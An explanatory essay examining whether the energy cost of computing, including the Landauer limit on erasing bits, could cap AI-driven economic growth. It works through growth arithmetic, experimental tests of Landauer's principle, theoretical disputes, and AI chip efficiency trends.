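# Energy and the Landauer limit as bounds on economic growth driven by AI

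## What is the claim, and what is needed to judge it?

Computers run on electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Some of that heat is unavoidable, because erasing one bit of information, the smallest unit a computer stores, releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Physicists call this minimum the Landauer limit, after Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. It has recently become relevant to economists because some think artificial intelligence (AI) could do most of the world's work, including research, and make the world economy grow perhaps ten times faster than today. Such an economy would run on computing. If computing requires a minimum amount of energy, and the energy people can capture is finite, then growth has to stop at some point.

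People disagree about where physical limits would stop AI-driven growth. The economist Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, concludes that the physics of heat and energy already rules out an AI-driven growth explosion. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect that if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity for heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data or money. Others accept the same physics but think the limits are much too far away to matter this century. Most of the dispute is about how far away the limits are and how fast growth would approach them, so judging it requires arithmetic with the right numbers.

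### The chain of argument

Written out as steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Producing things with AI, and doing research with AI, takes computing.
2. Computing takes energy.
3. The energy per operation can fall only so far.
4. The energy an economy can capture has a maximum, and so does the heat it can get rid of.

Computing therefore has a maximum rate, which is the maximum energy available per second divided by the minimum energy per operation. An economy that grows by adding computing stops growing when it reaches that rate.

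Step 1 draws on growth theory, which usually treats human labour as the input that limits growth, since a firm can reinvest its profits in more machines but not in more people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to do human work would remove that limit, because output could buy chips that do the work of more people and so produce more output. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes the end point of this process as an economy whose output grows at the same rate as its computing. Energy matters in such an economy because it could replace labour as the input that limits growth.

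This is also the weakest step, because better software gets more useful work out of the same computing, and people may come to spend their money on things that need little of it. Nobody disputes step 2. Step 3 has a known gap. The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer that erased none would avoid it. Herrmann-Pillath doubts that this helps much in practice, because he thinks real machines cannot reach even the Landauer minimum.

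Step 4 depends a good deal on whether the economy stays on Earth. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) treats heat as a barrier separate from energy supply, because even carbon-free power stations would still warm the atmosphere if AI kept expanding. Its suggested solution is to move energy-intensive production off the planet.

### Power, efficiency and the rate of computing

A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, and a gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Papers often use "FLOPS" or "flops" for either. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000.

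One equation ties these together:

computing rate (FLOP/s) = power for AI chips (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule)

Computing speed equals power multiplied by the computation done per joule. This holds by definition, since a watt is a joule per second. A data centre whose chips draw 1 gigawatt (10^9 joules per second) and do 10^12 FLOP per joule computes at 10^21 FLOP/s. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing at about 10^22 FLOP/s in 2025, or ten such data centres. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s for a human brain, so one such data centre would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Erdil and Besiroglu use 10^15, which would raise the number to a million. Estimates of how many "AI workers" a given amount of computing could supply can therefore differ by a factor of 1,000, depending on the figure used for the brain.

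The power in the equation is the power that reaches the chips, which is less than the site draws from the grid. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) calculates the share that reaches them by multiplying two fractions. One is the share of power left after conversion and distribution. The other is COP/(1 + COP), where COP, the coefficient of performance, is the heat the cooling system removes per joule it uses. If 90% of the power remains after conversion and distribution and the COP is 4, the chips get at most 0.9 × 4/5, or 72%, of what the site draws. Eliminating these losses would raise computing by 39%, a useful gain, but it could happen only once and so does little to support an argument about decades of growth.

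Because the computing rate is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of power and efficiency. (Strictly, this holds for continuous growth rates. With yearly figures, multiply the factors instead: if power doubles in a year and efficiency goes up by half, computing triples.)

The Landauer limit by itself can't stop computing from growing, because it limits only how efficient chips can be, not how much power they are given. Once chips are as efficient as they can get, computing still grows as fast as people add power, and it stops growing only when power does. An argument from the Landauer limit to the end of growth is therefore incomplete without a limit on power.

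Energy efficiency and energy use are both rising. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all reported better energy efficiency in 2026, according to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026), but Google's electricity consumption rose more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, or about 24% a year.

Better software also lets the same hardware do more, so effective compute is defined as physical computing multiplied by the gain from software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of a unit of computing today producing results that took two or more units a year ago. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows tenfold per year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result down from 11.25. At that rate, effective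 compute would grow by a factor of 10^10 over ten more years.

Their hardware factors multiply computing per dollar by dollars spent, whereas the equation above multiplies computing per joule by power. Both describe the same chips, but only the energy version makes a physical limit easy to see, since no law of physics directly limits how much computing a dollar can buy. A trend that looks healthy when measured in dollars may therefore be approaching the limit on computing per joule.

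### How long it takes to reach a ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time is roughly 70 divided by that percentage: about 23 years at 3% a year. (The shortcut gets rough at high rates. At 30% the true figure is 2.6 years.)

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply this to energy. They write demand as D(t) = D(0) × e^(rt), where D(0) is demand today and r is the continuous growth rate. Set demand equal to a fixed ceiling M, solve for the time, and out comes

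t = ln(M / D(0)) / r

The ratio M/D(0) is the headroom, the number of times over that demand could still multiply. What counts is its logarithm, in effect the number of doublings that fit inside it. Here are the years it takes to use up various amounts of headroom:

| Headroom | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 15% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 78 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 234 | 49 | 26 |
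| 1,000,000 times | 467 | 99 | 53 |

Growth at a constant rate takes only twice as long to reach a ceiling a million times above today's level as one a thousand times above it. Mistakes about the ceiling therefore have little effect on the date growth reaches it. At 30% growth, a tenfold error moves that date by nine years. Mistakes about the growth rate matter more, since doubling the rate halves the time. This is why Nachtrieb and Smith focus on AI, which they think could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% a year to 15%. That would bring limits that looked centuries away to within decades.

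The same arithmetic can also be reassuring. Even two orders of magnitude of headroom allows a hundredfold expansion, which would take nearly 18 years at 30% growth a year.

The formula assumes that growth holds steady until it reaches the limit, which it almost certainly would not. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually slows well before the limit, tracing an S-shaped curve. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves expect higher electricity prices to slow the build-out of AI if supply falls behind. It's safer to read t as the date by which the trend must have ended than as a forecast that it will last until then.

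### A cap on size and a cap on speed

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu refine this by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a crash doesn't count. The ordinary growth rate is about a tenth of that 30%. The International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for 2026, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

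The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, sensibly recommend turning growth rates into levels before judging them. An economy growing 16.6% a year is ten times larger after 15 years and a hundred times larger after 30. At 30% a year, it is about 50 times larger after 15 years and about 2,600 times larger after 30.

A claim that physics limits the economy can mean that physics caps how large the economy can become, or that it caps how fast the economy can grow in the coming decades. The difference matters, but writers on limits often switch between the two claims without saying so.

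Few people dispute the cap on size. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that resource constraints must bind eventually, and say the question is whether they bind quickly enough to prevent explosive growth. Restrepo's model assumes that computing grows without bound, but he defends this as a description of the near and middle term and cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 FLOP/s. That is 33 orders of magnitude above the 10^21 he gives for today. If computing grew 30% a year, it would reach that level in about 290 years.

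A physical limit on the size of the economy doesn't imply a limit on how fast it can grow. If the economy grew 30% a year for two decades, it would end up 190 times larger. Even if it then reached a physical limit and stopped growing, explosive growth would already have happened. Growth could also be slow for reasons unrelated to thermodynamics. For example, slow permits and a shortage of chip factories could hold it to 4% a year for the rest of the century, with the economy still far below every physical limit.

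To show that physics caps the speed, someone would have to show that the headroom is small, or that some physical obstacle keeps people from adding power and improving chips quickly. There is little public work on how fast an economy with advanced AI could build things. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) could name only one study that starts from explicit assumptions about AI and works out the engineering. In that study, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could double on a scale of weeks. A single design on paper is weak evidence, but it does show that a cap on speed needs its own argument.

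Herrmann-Pillath asserts the cap on speed outright, but his essay does not estimate the headroom or how quickly AI would use it up. It therefore establishes that computing requires energy, but not how much growth the energy would allow. Nachtrieb and Smith supply numbers and stress how soon steady exponential growth would exhaust even enormous resources. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth from AI.

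Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object to Restrepo's assumption, arguing that the growth of computing may not persist and that his results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, if computing is bounded, physical jobs that need a great deal of it could stay with humans indefinitely, even while the economy grows.

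Moll and Imas also doubt explosive growth, but mostly for economic reasons. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they insist that standard growth theory does not rule out faster growth. Their reasons include slow adoption, work that is hard to automate, and weak demand for the extra output. Scarce physical inputs are only one of many. If they are right, 4% world economic growth in 2040 would not be evidence that the Landauer limit, or any other physical limit, had held growth back.

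## What does the Landauer limit forbid?

The Landauer limit applies to erasure, which means resetting a memory to a standard state regardless of what it held before. Erasing bits releases, on average, at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (a warm room at 27 °C is 300 kelvin) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The formula follows from the second law of thermodynamics by a short derivation.

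### Deriving it from one bit

A memory can store a bit in two states of equal energy, such as a particle in the left half of a box (0) or the right half (1). Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so if 0 and 1 are equally likely, the memory has an entropy of k ln 2. Erasing the bit by resetting it to 1 leaves only one possible state. Since ln 1 = 0, the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2, to zero.

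The second law does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least what the memory lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, which gives Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, erasing one bit releases at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The reset leaves the memory's energy unchanged, so an outside source has to supply this heat as work.

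It might seem that half the resets should be free, since a memory that already holds 1 needs no change. But a procedure that first checks what the memory holds has made a copy of the bit, and then the copy needs erasing. (If two copies are known to match, one of them can be wiped for nothing, as the physicist Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out. The last copy is the one that costs.)

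Ordinary logic erases information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. With random inputs and no saved copy, the gate destroys about 1.19 bits each time it runs and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for an operation that loses no information, such as swapping 0 and 1, and a reversible computer would use only such operations.

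The limit applies on average. Random thermal motion makes the heat released vary from one erasure to the next, so a single erasure can fall below the limit. *Shakin' All Over* (Myrvold, 2020) borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's comparison of nature to a well-run casino, where a gambler can win now and then but no betting system wins reliably.

### What the experiments measured

Physicists took fifty years to test the limit, largely because the heat involved is so small. They eventually calculated the heat from a particle's path through known forces instead of measuring it directly.

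Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, stored a bit in the position of a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser switching between two points 10,000 times a second created two wells where the bead could rest, with a barrier between them. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, dragged the bead towards the right-hand well by moving the water around it, and raised the barrier again. The average heat released, typically measured over more than 600 cycles, fell as the cycles got longer and levelled off at the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. Some single cycles released less heat than the limit.

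Their resets worked at most about 95% of the time, though, and less reliable erasure takes less energy. By their formula, a reset that succeeds 90% of the time needs only 0.37 kT, about half the 0.69 kT needed for one that always succeeds.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, fixed this with a higher barrier. They tracked a 200-nanometre particle with a camera, and every hundredth of a second a computer applied the voltage that would push the particle as if it sat in a pair of wells. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work when extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles. In a control, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but without the tilt, so the particle ended up in either well at random and nothing was erased. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. I think the control is the more telling result, because it ties the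 work to erasure and not to moving the barrier.

Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, used magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which are closer to the bits on a hard disk than beads in water are. One magnetic field removed the barrier between "up" and "down", and a second pushed the magnets to 1. The team calculated the energy lost from how far the magnetisation lagged behind the fields. Across runs between 300 and 400 kelvin, they measured 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Five trials at room temperature averaged 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10^-21 joules, about twice the limit. They attributed most of the excess to slightly misaligned magnets. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a review, lists further tests on single electrons near 0.1 kelvin and on a trapped ion.

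The energy figures for all three set-ups exclude the apparatus. The laser in the bead experiment ran at 15 milliwatts or more, so in a 25-second cycle it emitted over 10^20 times the heat under study. Jun and colleagues consider such equipment irrelevant, and for testing a minimum they are right. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that reshaping the wells uses at least several kT of energy, which the energy balance omits. This objection doesn't undermine the limit as a minimum, but it does mean that nobody has shown a complete machine, controls included, working anywhere near it.

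### The dispute over the proof

Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, raised the best-known objection to the usual proofs of Landauer's principle. It concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. The standard explanation is that the demon must eventually erase its memory, which releases enough heat to offset the entropy reduction from sorting. Earman and Norton argued that if this explanation assumes the demon obeys the second law, Landauer's principle adds nothing new. If it doesn't, the link between information and entropy needs independent support, which they thought nobody had provided.

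The derivation above takes the first option, since it assumes the second law. Bennett concedes this point, which he considers the objection with the most merit, but defends the principle as a useful restatement of the second law. In *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Bub argues that Earman and Norton are mistaken, because destroying information must increase entropy while acquiring it need not. This dispute hardly matters for a limit on computing, because a limit that merely restates the second law is as secure as the law itself.

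Norton's later objection matters more in practice. A molecular-scale step that is driven very gently can reverse, so it must be driven harder to finish reliably. In *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation* (Norton, 2010), he calculates that achieving 20 to 1 odds of completion produces at least 3k of entropy, compared with 0.69k for Landauer's erasure. This minimum applies to every step, whether or not it erases anything. He still holds this view in *Too Good to Be True* (Norton, 2026).

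Myrvold answers with a proof that allows for fluctuations of any size and doesn't assume that perfectly reversible processes exist. It shows that the less entropy a process creates when erasing a 0, the more it must create when erasing a 1. If erasing a 0 creates only 0.1k of entropy, erasing a 1 must create at least 2.35k, and the plain average of the two can never fall below 0.69k. He concedes to Norton that the theorem would be irrelevant if every molecular process wasted far more than this. But he argues that changing the forces slowly enough brings the expected waste as close to zero as one likes, however much single runs fluctuate.

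The control experiment by Jun and colleagues fits Myrvold's account, although Norton could fairly ask how much energy the feedback equipment dissipated. If Norton is right, computing dissipates more energy than Landauer's figure, but the increase is modest because the required dissipation grows only with the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 10^20 to 1 would require 46 kT per step, about 66 times the Landauer limit.

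### Why real erasure costs more

The derivation places no limit on how long an erasure can take, but a useful computer has to finish in a limited time. In the feedback trap, the work above the Landauer limit was inversely proportional to the duration of the cycle. The fitted curve gives a total work of about 2.1 kT for a 15-second erasure and 0.85 kT for a 150-second one. Transistors are far smaller and faster than the trap, so these times don't apply to chips, but the trade-off between speed and heat still does.

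Stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small systems driven quickly and far from equilibrium, provides a general theory of such energy requirements. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, start from an exact equation in which the heat released, divided by kT, equals the entropy the computer loses (in units of k) plus the entropy production, which is never negative. Landauer's limit is the case where entropy production is zero. They consider the limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers" because in practice entropy production accounts for nearly all the heat.

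One of the theorems they review gives a minimum for the second term when time is short:

entropy production ≥ (total change in the probabilities)² / (2 × average number of jumps between states)

When a random bit is reset to 1, the probabilities change from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, a total change of 1. Half of such bits are already 1, so the reset takes at least half a jump on average. With that few jumps, the theorem adds at least 1 kT to Landauer's 0.69 kT. If the bit has time for 50 jumps back and forth, the addition drops to 0.01 kT. This theorem alone therefore raises the minimum energy for one bit by a factor of two or three at most. Stronger versions exist, and a real device could use much more energy than any of them requires.

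It takes energy to reset a bit accurately and to keep it from flipping afterwards. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, reset a bit in a tiny mechanical device and related the heat to the chance of error. According to the formula from the bead experiment, going from 90% success to 100% adds only about 0.33 kT. Keeping the bit from flipping requires an energy barrier. In the bead experiment, a barrier of 8 kT held the bead for about 3,000 seconds on average, and each further 1 kT multiplied that time by 2.7, so holding it for ten years would take a barrier of about 20 kT. A slow enough machine could in principle recover the energy it uses to raise and lower barriers.

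A bound from Wolpert and colleagues suggests that producing accurate signals could dissipate far more energy than erasing bits. In a steady-state system, a flow that varies by 1% around its average must produce at least 20,000k of entropy over the period in question. That figure is for the whole flow, not for each bit, and the steady-state condition doesn't describe a clocked processor.

A physical process can be tuned to waste no energy on one particular mix of inputs, but it then wastes some on any other mix. This waste is called the mismatch cost. For example, an eraser tuned for bits that are 0 half the time might receive bits that are 0 90% of the time. These bits are more predictable and have less entropy to lose, so the Landauer minimum for erasing them is only 0.33 kT per bit. The eraser still releases 0.69 kT, which makes the mismatch cost 0.37 kT. An eraser tuned for bits that are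 0 99% of the time would release an average of 2.3 kT per bit if it received random bits.

Ordinary computers can't avoid this kind of waste. They repeat the same physical process on every clock cycle, but the statistics of the data change between cycles, so the process can't suit them all. Building computers from separate parts adds more waste. For example, two bits that always match contain only one bit of information, but erasing them independently takes at least the minimum energy needed to erase two.

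Living cells give some idea of how efficient computation can be within these constraints. According to Wolpert and colleagues, ribosomes, which read genetic instructions to build proteins, do their simple decoding within a factor of ten of Landauer's limit, and biological computers are generally within one or two orders of magnitude of it. Today's chips are much further away.

### Limits for neural networks

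If we assume for simplicity that each arithmetic step in AI erases a 32-bit number, the Landauer limit sets a minimum of about 10^-19 joules per FLOP, or at most 10^19 FLOP per joule. Tkachenko (2025) argues in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* that the true minimum energy is far lower, because most of a neural network's arithmetic need not erase anything.

Each layer of a network does two things. It multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds them up, and then it passes each sum through an activation function, which in his model outputs zero if the sum is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Light passing through glass, for example, can perform the sums without any minimum loss. The activation function is irreversible, and Tkachenko treats each neuron's on-or-off state as a bit that must be overwritten. His minimum for one pass is

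energy = 2 kT ln 2 × number of neurons × fraction that switch from on to off

(The factor of 2 is there because he assumes about as many neurons switch on as off.) He considers a network with as many neurons as the brain, 10^11, each switching about ten times a second. That is 10^12 irreversible operations a second, which at room temperature would take a minimum of about 3 billionths of a watt.

The bound shows that 10^19 FLOP per joule is a limit for one way of doing the arithmetic, not for neural networks in general. It is not an engineering target, because it leaves out noise in the analogue parts and the energy needed to read signals accurately. It also counts only whether a neuron is on. A neuron that outputs zero also discards how negative its sum was, unless the machine stores that information somewhere.

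Training has its own bound. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a learning system can gain at most one bit of knowledge about its environment for each kT ln 2 of heat it releases, or 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at 300 kelvin. This holds only if the system reuses its memory. With an endless supply of blank memory from outside, it could copy data for almost no heat, but whoever supplied the memory would have used that energy to blank it. The bound is extremely loose, since a system that learned ten trillion bits would have to release only 3 × 10^-8 joules.

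### Does cooling the computer help?

Since the limit is proportional to temperature, a computer at 3 kelvin could erase a bit for a hundredth of the heat it needs at 300 kelvin. The trouble is getting that heat out. On a warm planet a refrigerator has to pump it up to the temperature of the surroundings, and the second law sets a minimum for the work this takes. Tkachenko gives the short proof. If the computer runs at temperature T* and releases heat E, and the surroundings are at T, then

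total energy (computer plus refrigerator) ≥ E × T/T*

In the example, erasing a bit releases 2.87 × 10^-23 joules of heat, and an ideal refrigerator uses 99 times that much energy to remove it. The total is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, exactly the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators use more, so refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the cold saves on erasure. Cooling may still reduce the total energy use of a machine operating far above the limit, if the cold cuts its other losses by more than the refrigerator adds.

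Naturally cold surroundings lower the limit without the energy a refrigerator would use. Moving a data centre from a place at 27 °C to one at 0 °C lowers it by 9%, which would hardly justify the move by itself. A computer that could shed its heat at the temperature of deep space, about 2.7 kelvin, would get about 110 times as many erasures from each joule as one at 27 °C. But a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Halving the temperature halves the minimum energy per erasure but cuts the heat each square metre can shed by a factor of 16, so each square metre supports only an eighth as many erasures per second. Cold surroundings therefore help most where energy is scarce and there is plenty of room for radiators.

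### Does this rule out explosive growth?

In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, Herrmann-Pillath argues that real computers cannot reach Landauer's limit even in theory, because the limit comes from the physics of systems in equilibrium and real computers are not in equilibrium. He suspects that large language models are especially wasteful because they collect and store so much data.

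Herrmann-Pillath's premise is sound. Wolpert and colleagues agree that nearly any constraint on how a computer works raises the minimum energy it needs, and they expect this increase could become the main limit on energy use as technology improves. But the increase could still be tiny, and Herrmann-Pillath doesn't estimate how far the real minimum lies above Landauer's. He describes his point about language models as a "hunch".

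Suppose the real minimum were 100 times the Landauer limit, at the upper end of the range for living cells. For a fixed supply of power, the maximum rate of computing would be 100 times lower, and computing that grew 30% a year would reach it about 18 years sooner. That would rule out explosive growth only if the Landauer limit itself left little room for growth.

Herrmann-Pillath adds that AI could not escape this constraint through better engineering, because finding the most efficient computer is probably a problem no algorithm can solve. Even if that is true, engineers rarely need the best possible design, and being unable to find it doesn't stop them from improving on the last one.

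## How far are today's chips from their limits?

The Landauer limit would allow ordinary logic circuits to do roughly 100,000 times more arithmetic per joule than today's AI chips do. Better transistors can close only part of that gap. According to the most detailed estimate, they could make chips at most a few hundred times more efficient than today's. At the recent rate of improvement, chips would reach that level in the early 2040s.

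### What current chips do per joule

A figure in FLOP per joule means little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. Scientific computing typically uses 64 bits. AI needs far less accuracy, so its chips now use 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which takes less energy per operation. Manufacturers also often quote "sparse" speeds, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The figures here are "dense" ones, which count only the operations the chip performs.

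Nvidia's newest chip is called Rubin. NVIDIA lists it at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit. Its power rating has reportedly gone up from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Dividing speed by power gives the bottom row of this table, in trillions (10^12) of FLOP per joule:

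| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2.1 | 4.3 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

(A few of the Nvidia entries rest on the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. The Ironwood row divides the speed of a full installation of 9,216 chips by the 10 megawatts reported in ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), so it includes some equipment besides the chips.)

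Rubin does less 16-bit arithmetic per joule than the B200 did two years earlier. All of Nvidia's recent gains are at 8 and 4 bits. Google has since announced a training chip, the TPU 8t, with a 4-bit speed of 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about a third of Rubin's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. These are speeds per chip, so without a power rating they don't show which chip is more efficient.

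These are peak figures, and real work falls well short of them because chips spend time and energy waiting for data and moving it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much computing a civilisation could support, uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for 2026. NVIDIA's figures for a whole site imply much higher efficiency. It fits 40,000 Rubin chips into 100 megawatts, which works out at 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit FLOP per joule, nearly the efficiency of the bare chip. But that leaves 2.5 kilowatts per chip for everything, including cooling and networking, so the chips presumably run below their 2.3-kilowatt rating. In AI data centres generally, such chips account for only about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

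### How fast efficiency has improved

Koomey's law, named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the long-run growth in computations per joule. According to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), this number doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that. Supercomputers have kept roughly to the slower pace. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient ones went from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, which is a doubling about every two and a half years.

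AI chips have improved faster, though estimates differ. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, and Epoch AI still uses the 40% figure. The most recent estimate comes from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about whether to store AI-generated images or make them again on demand. It finds that the energy per 16-bit operation on Nvidia's data-centre chips fell 31% a year, so operations per joule rose 45% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. The highest estimate is 55% a year, a doubling every 1.57 years. It comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which uses Nvidia's fastest chip of each year between 2007 and 2025.

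The 55% figure includes some gains that can't happen again. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. In 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers together in one operation. The two changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Without that gain, the average over the 18 years drops from 55% to about 37%.

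Progress at 16 bits has also slowed. In the figures from Zheng and colleagues, a trillion operations took 14.1 joules on Nvidia's P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency improved elevenfold in the first four years but less than threefold, or about 31% a year, in the next four. The same work takes 0.58 joules on Rubin, more than on the B200.

### How much of the gain comes from using fewer bits?

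Chip designers can reduce the energy an operation uses by improving the circuits or by using numbers with fewer bits. Only the circuit improvements can continue for long, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice, to 2 bits and then 1.

Zheng and colleagues found that operations per joule rose 72% a year, instead of 45%, when they rated each chip at the lowest precision it supports. On a logarithmic scale, lower precision therefore accounts for about a third of the 72% growth.

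Google's record is similar. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) reports that peak performance per watt rose 29.3-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 53% a year. But the 2017 chip did 16-bit arithmetic, and the 2025 figure is for 8-bit. Ironwood, the 2025 chip, is half as fast at 16 bits, so the like-for-like gain is about 15-fold, or 40% a year. The gains were also uneven, with performance per watt rising only 6% between 2021 and 2023 before increasing sharply with Ironwood.

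Comparing chips at different numerical precisions can exaggerate progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress that starts with 16-bit speeds and ends with 4-bit ones, and say it yields nearly double the progress they find. A fair estimate of progress from the circuits alone is about 40% a year, perhaps less recently.

Some improvements also don't show up in peak arithmetic speed. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit speeds are about 3.5 times those of the previous generation at roughly twice the power, so the gain per joule is less than double. Yet NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per megawatt. Sharma attributes Rubin's advantage largely to faster memory and links between chips, which reduce the time the arithmetic circuits sit idle. This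 kind of gain ends once the circuits are busy all the time.

Memory could limit the efficiency of future chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per watt has grown only 19% a year, compared with 55% for 16-bit arithmetic per watt. If these trends continue, more and more of a chip's theoretical efficiency will go unused.

### A model of the limit for ordinary transistors

Nearly all present chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. To estimate how efficient it could become, Ho and colleagues split the energy of one operation into two parts. One part goes into switching transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up logic gates. The rest goes into charging and discharging the wires between them:

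energy per FLOP = (heat per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire takes up per volt. The model gives each quantity a range of values that an ideal future chip might achieve. The right-hand column shows the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of the product of its two ends), which is the natural middle for a range this wide.

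| Quantity | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 1.7 × 10^-19 joules |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 6.3 × 10^-11 farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

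The range for heat per switch is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. A transistor needs this much energy to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, and ordinary CMOS circuits turn the stored energy into heat each time they switch. The model excludes adiabatic circuits, which recover some of that energy. The paper gives the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, as 4 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, but that is the value of kT, and the correct limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The error hardly matters because the range comes from published estimates for transistors and spans a factor of 33.

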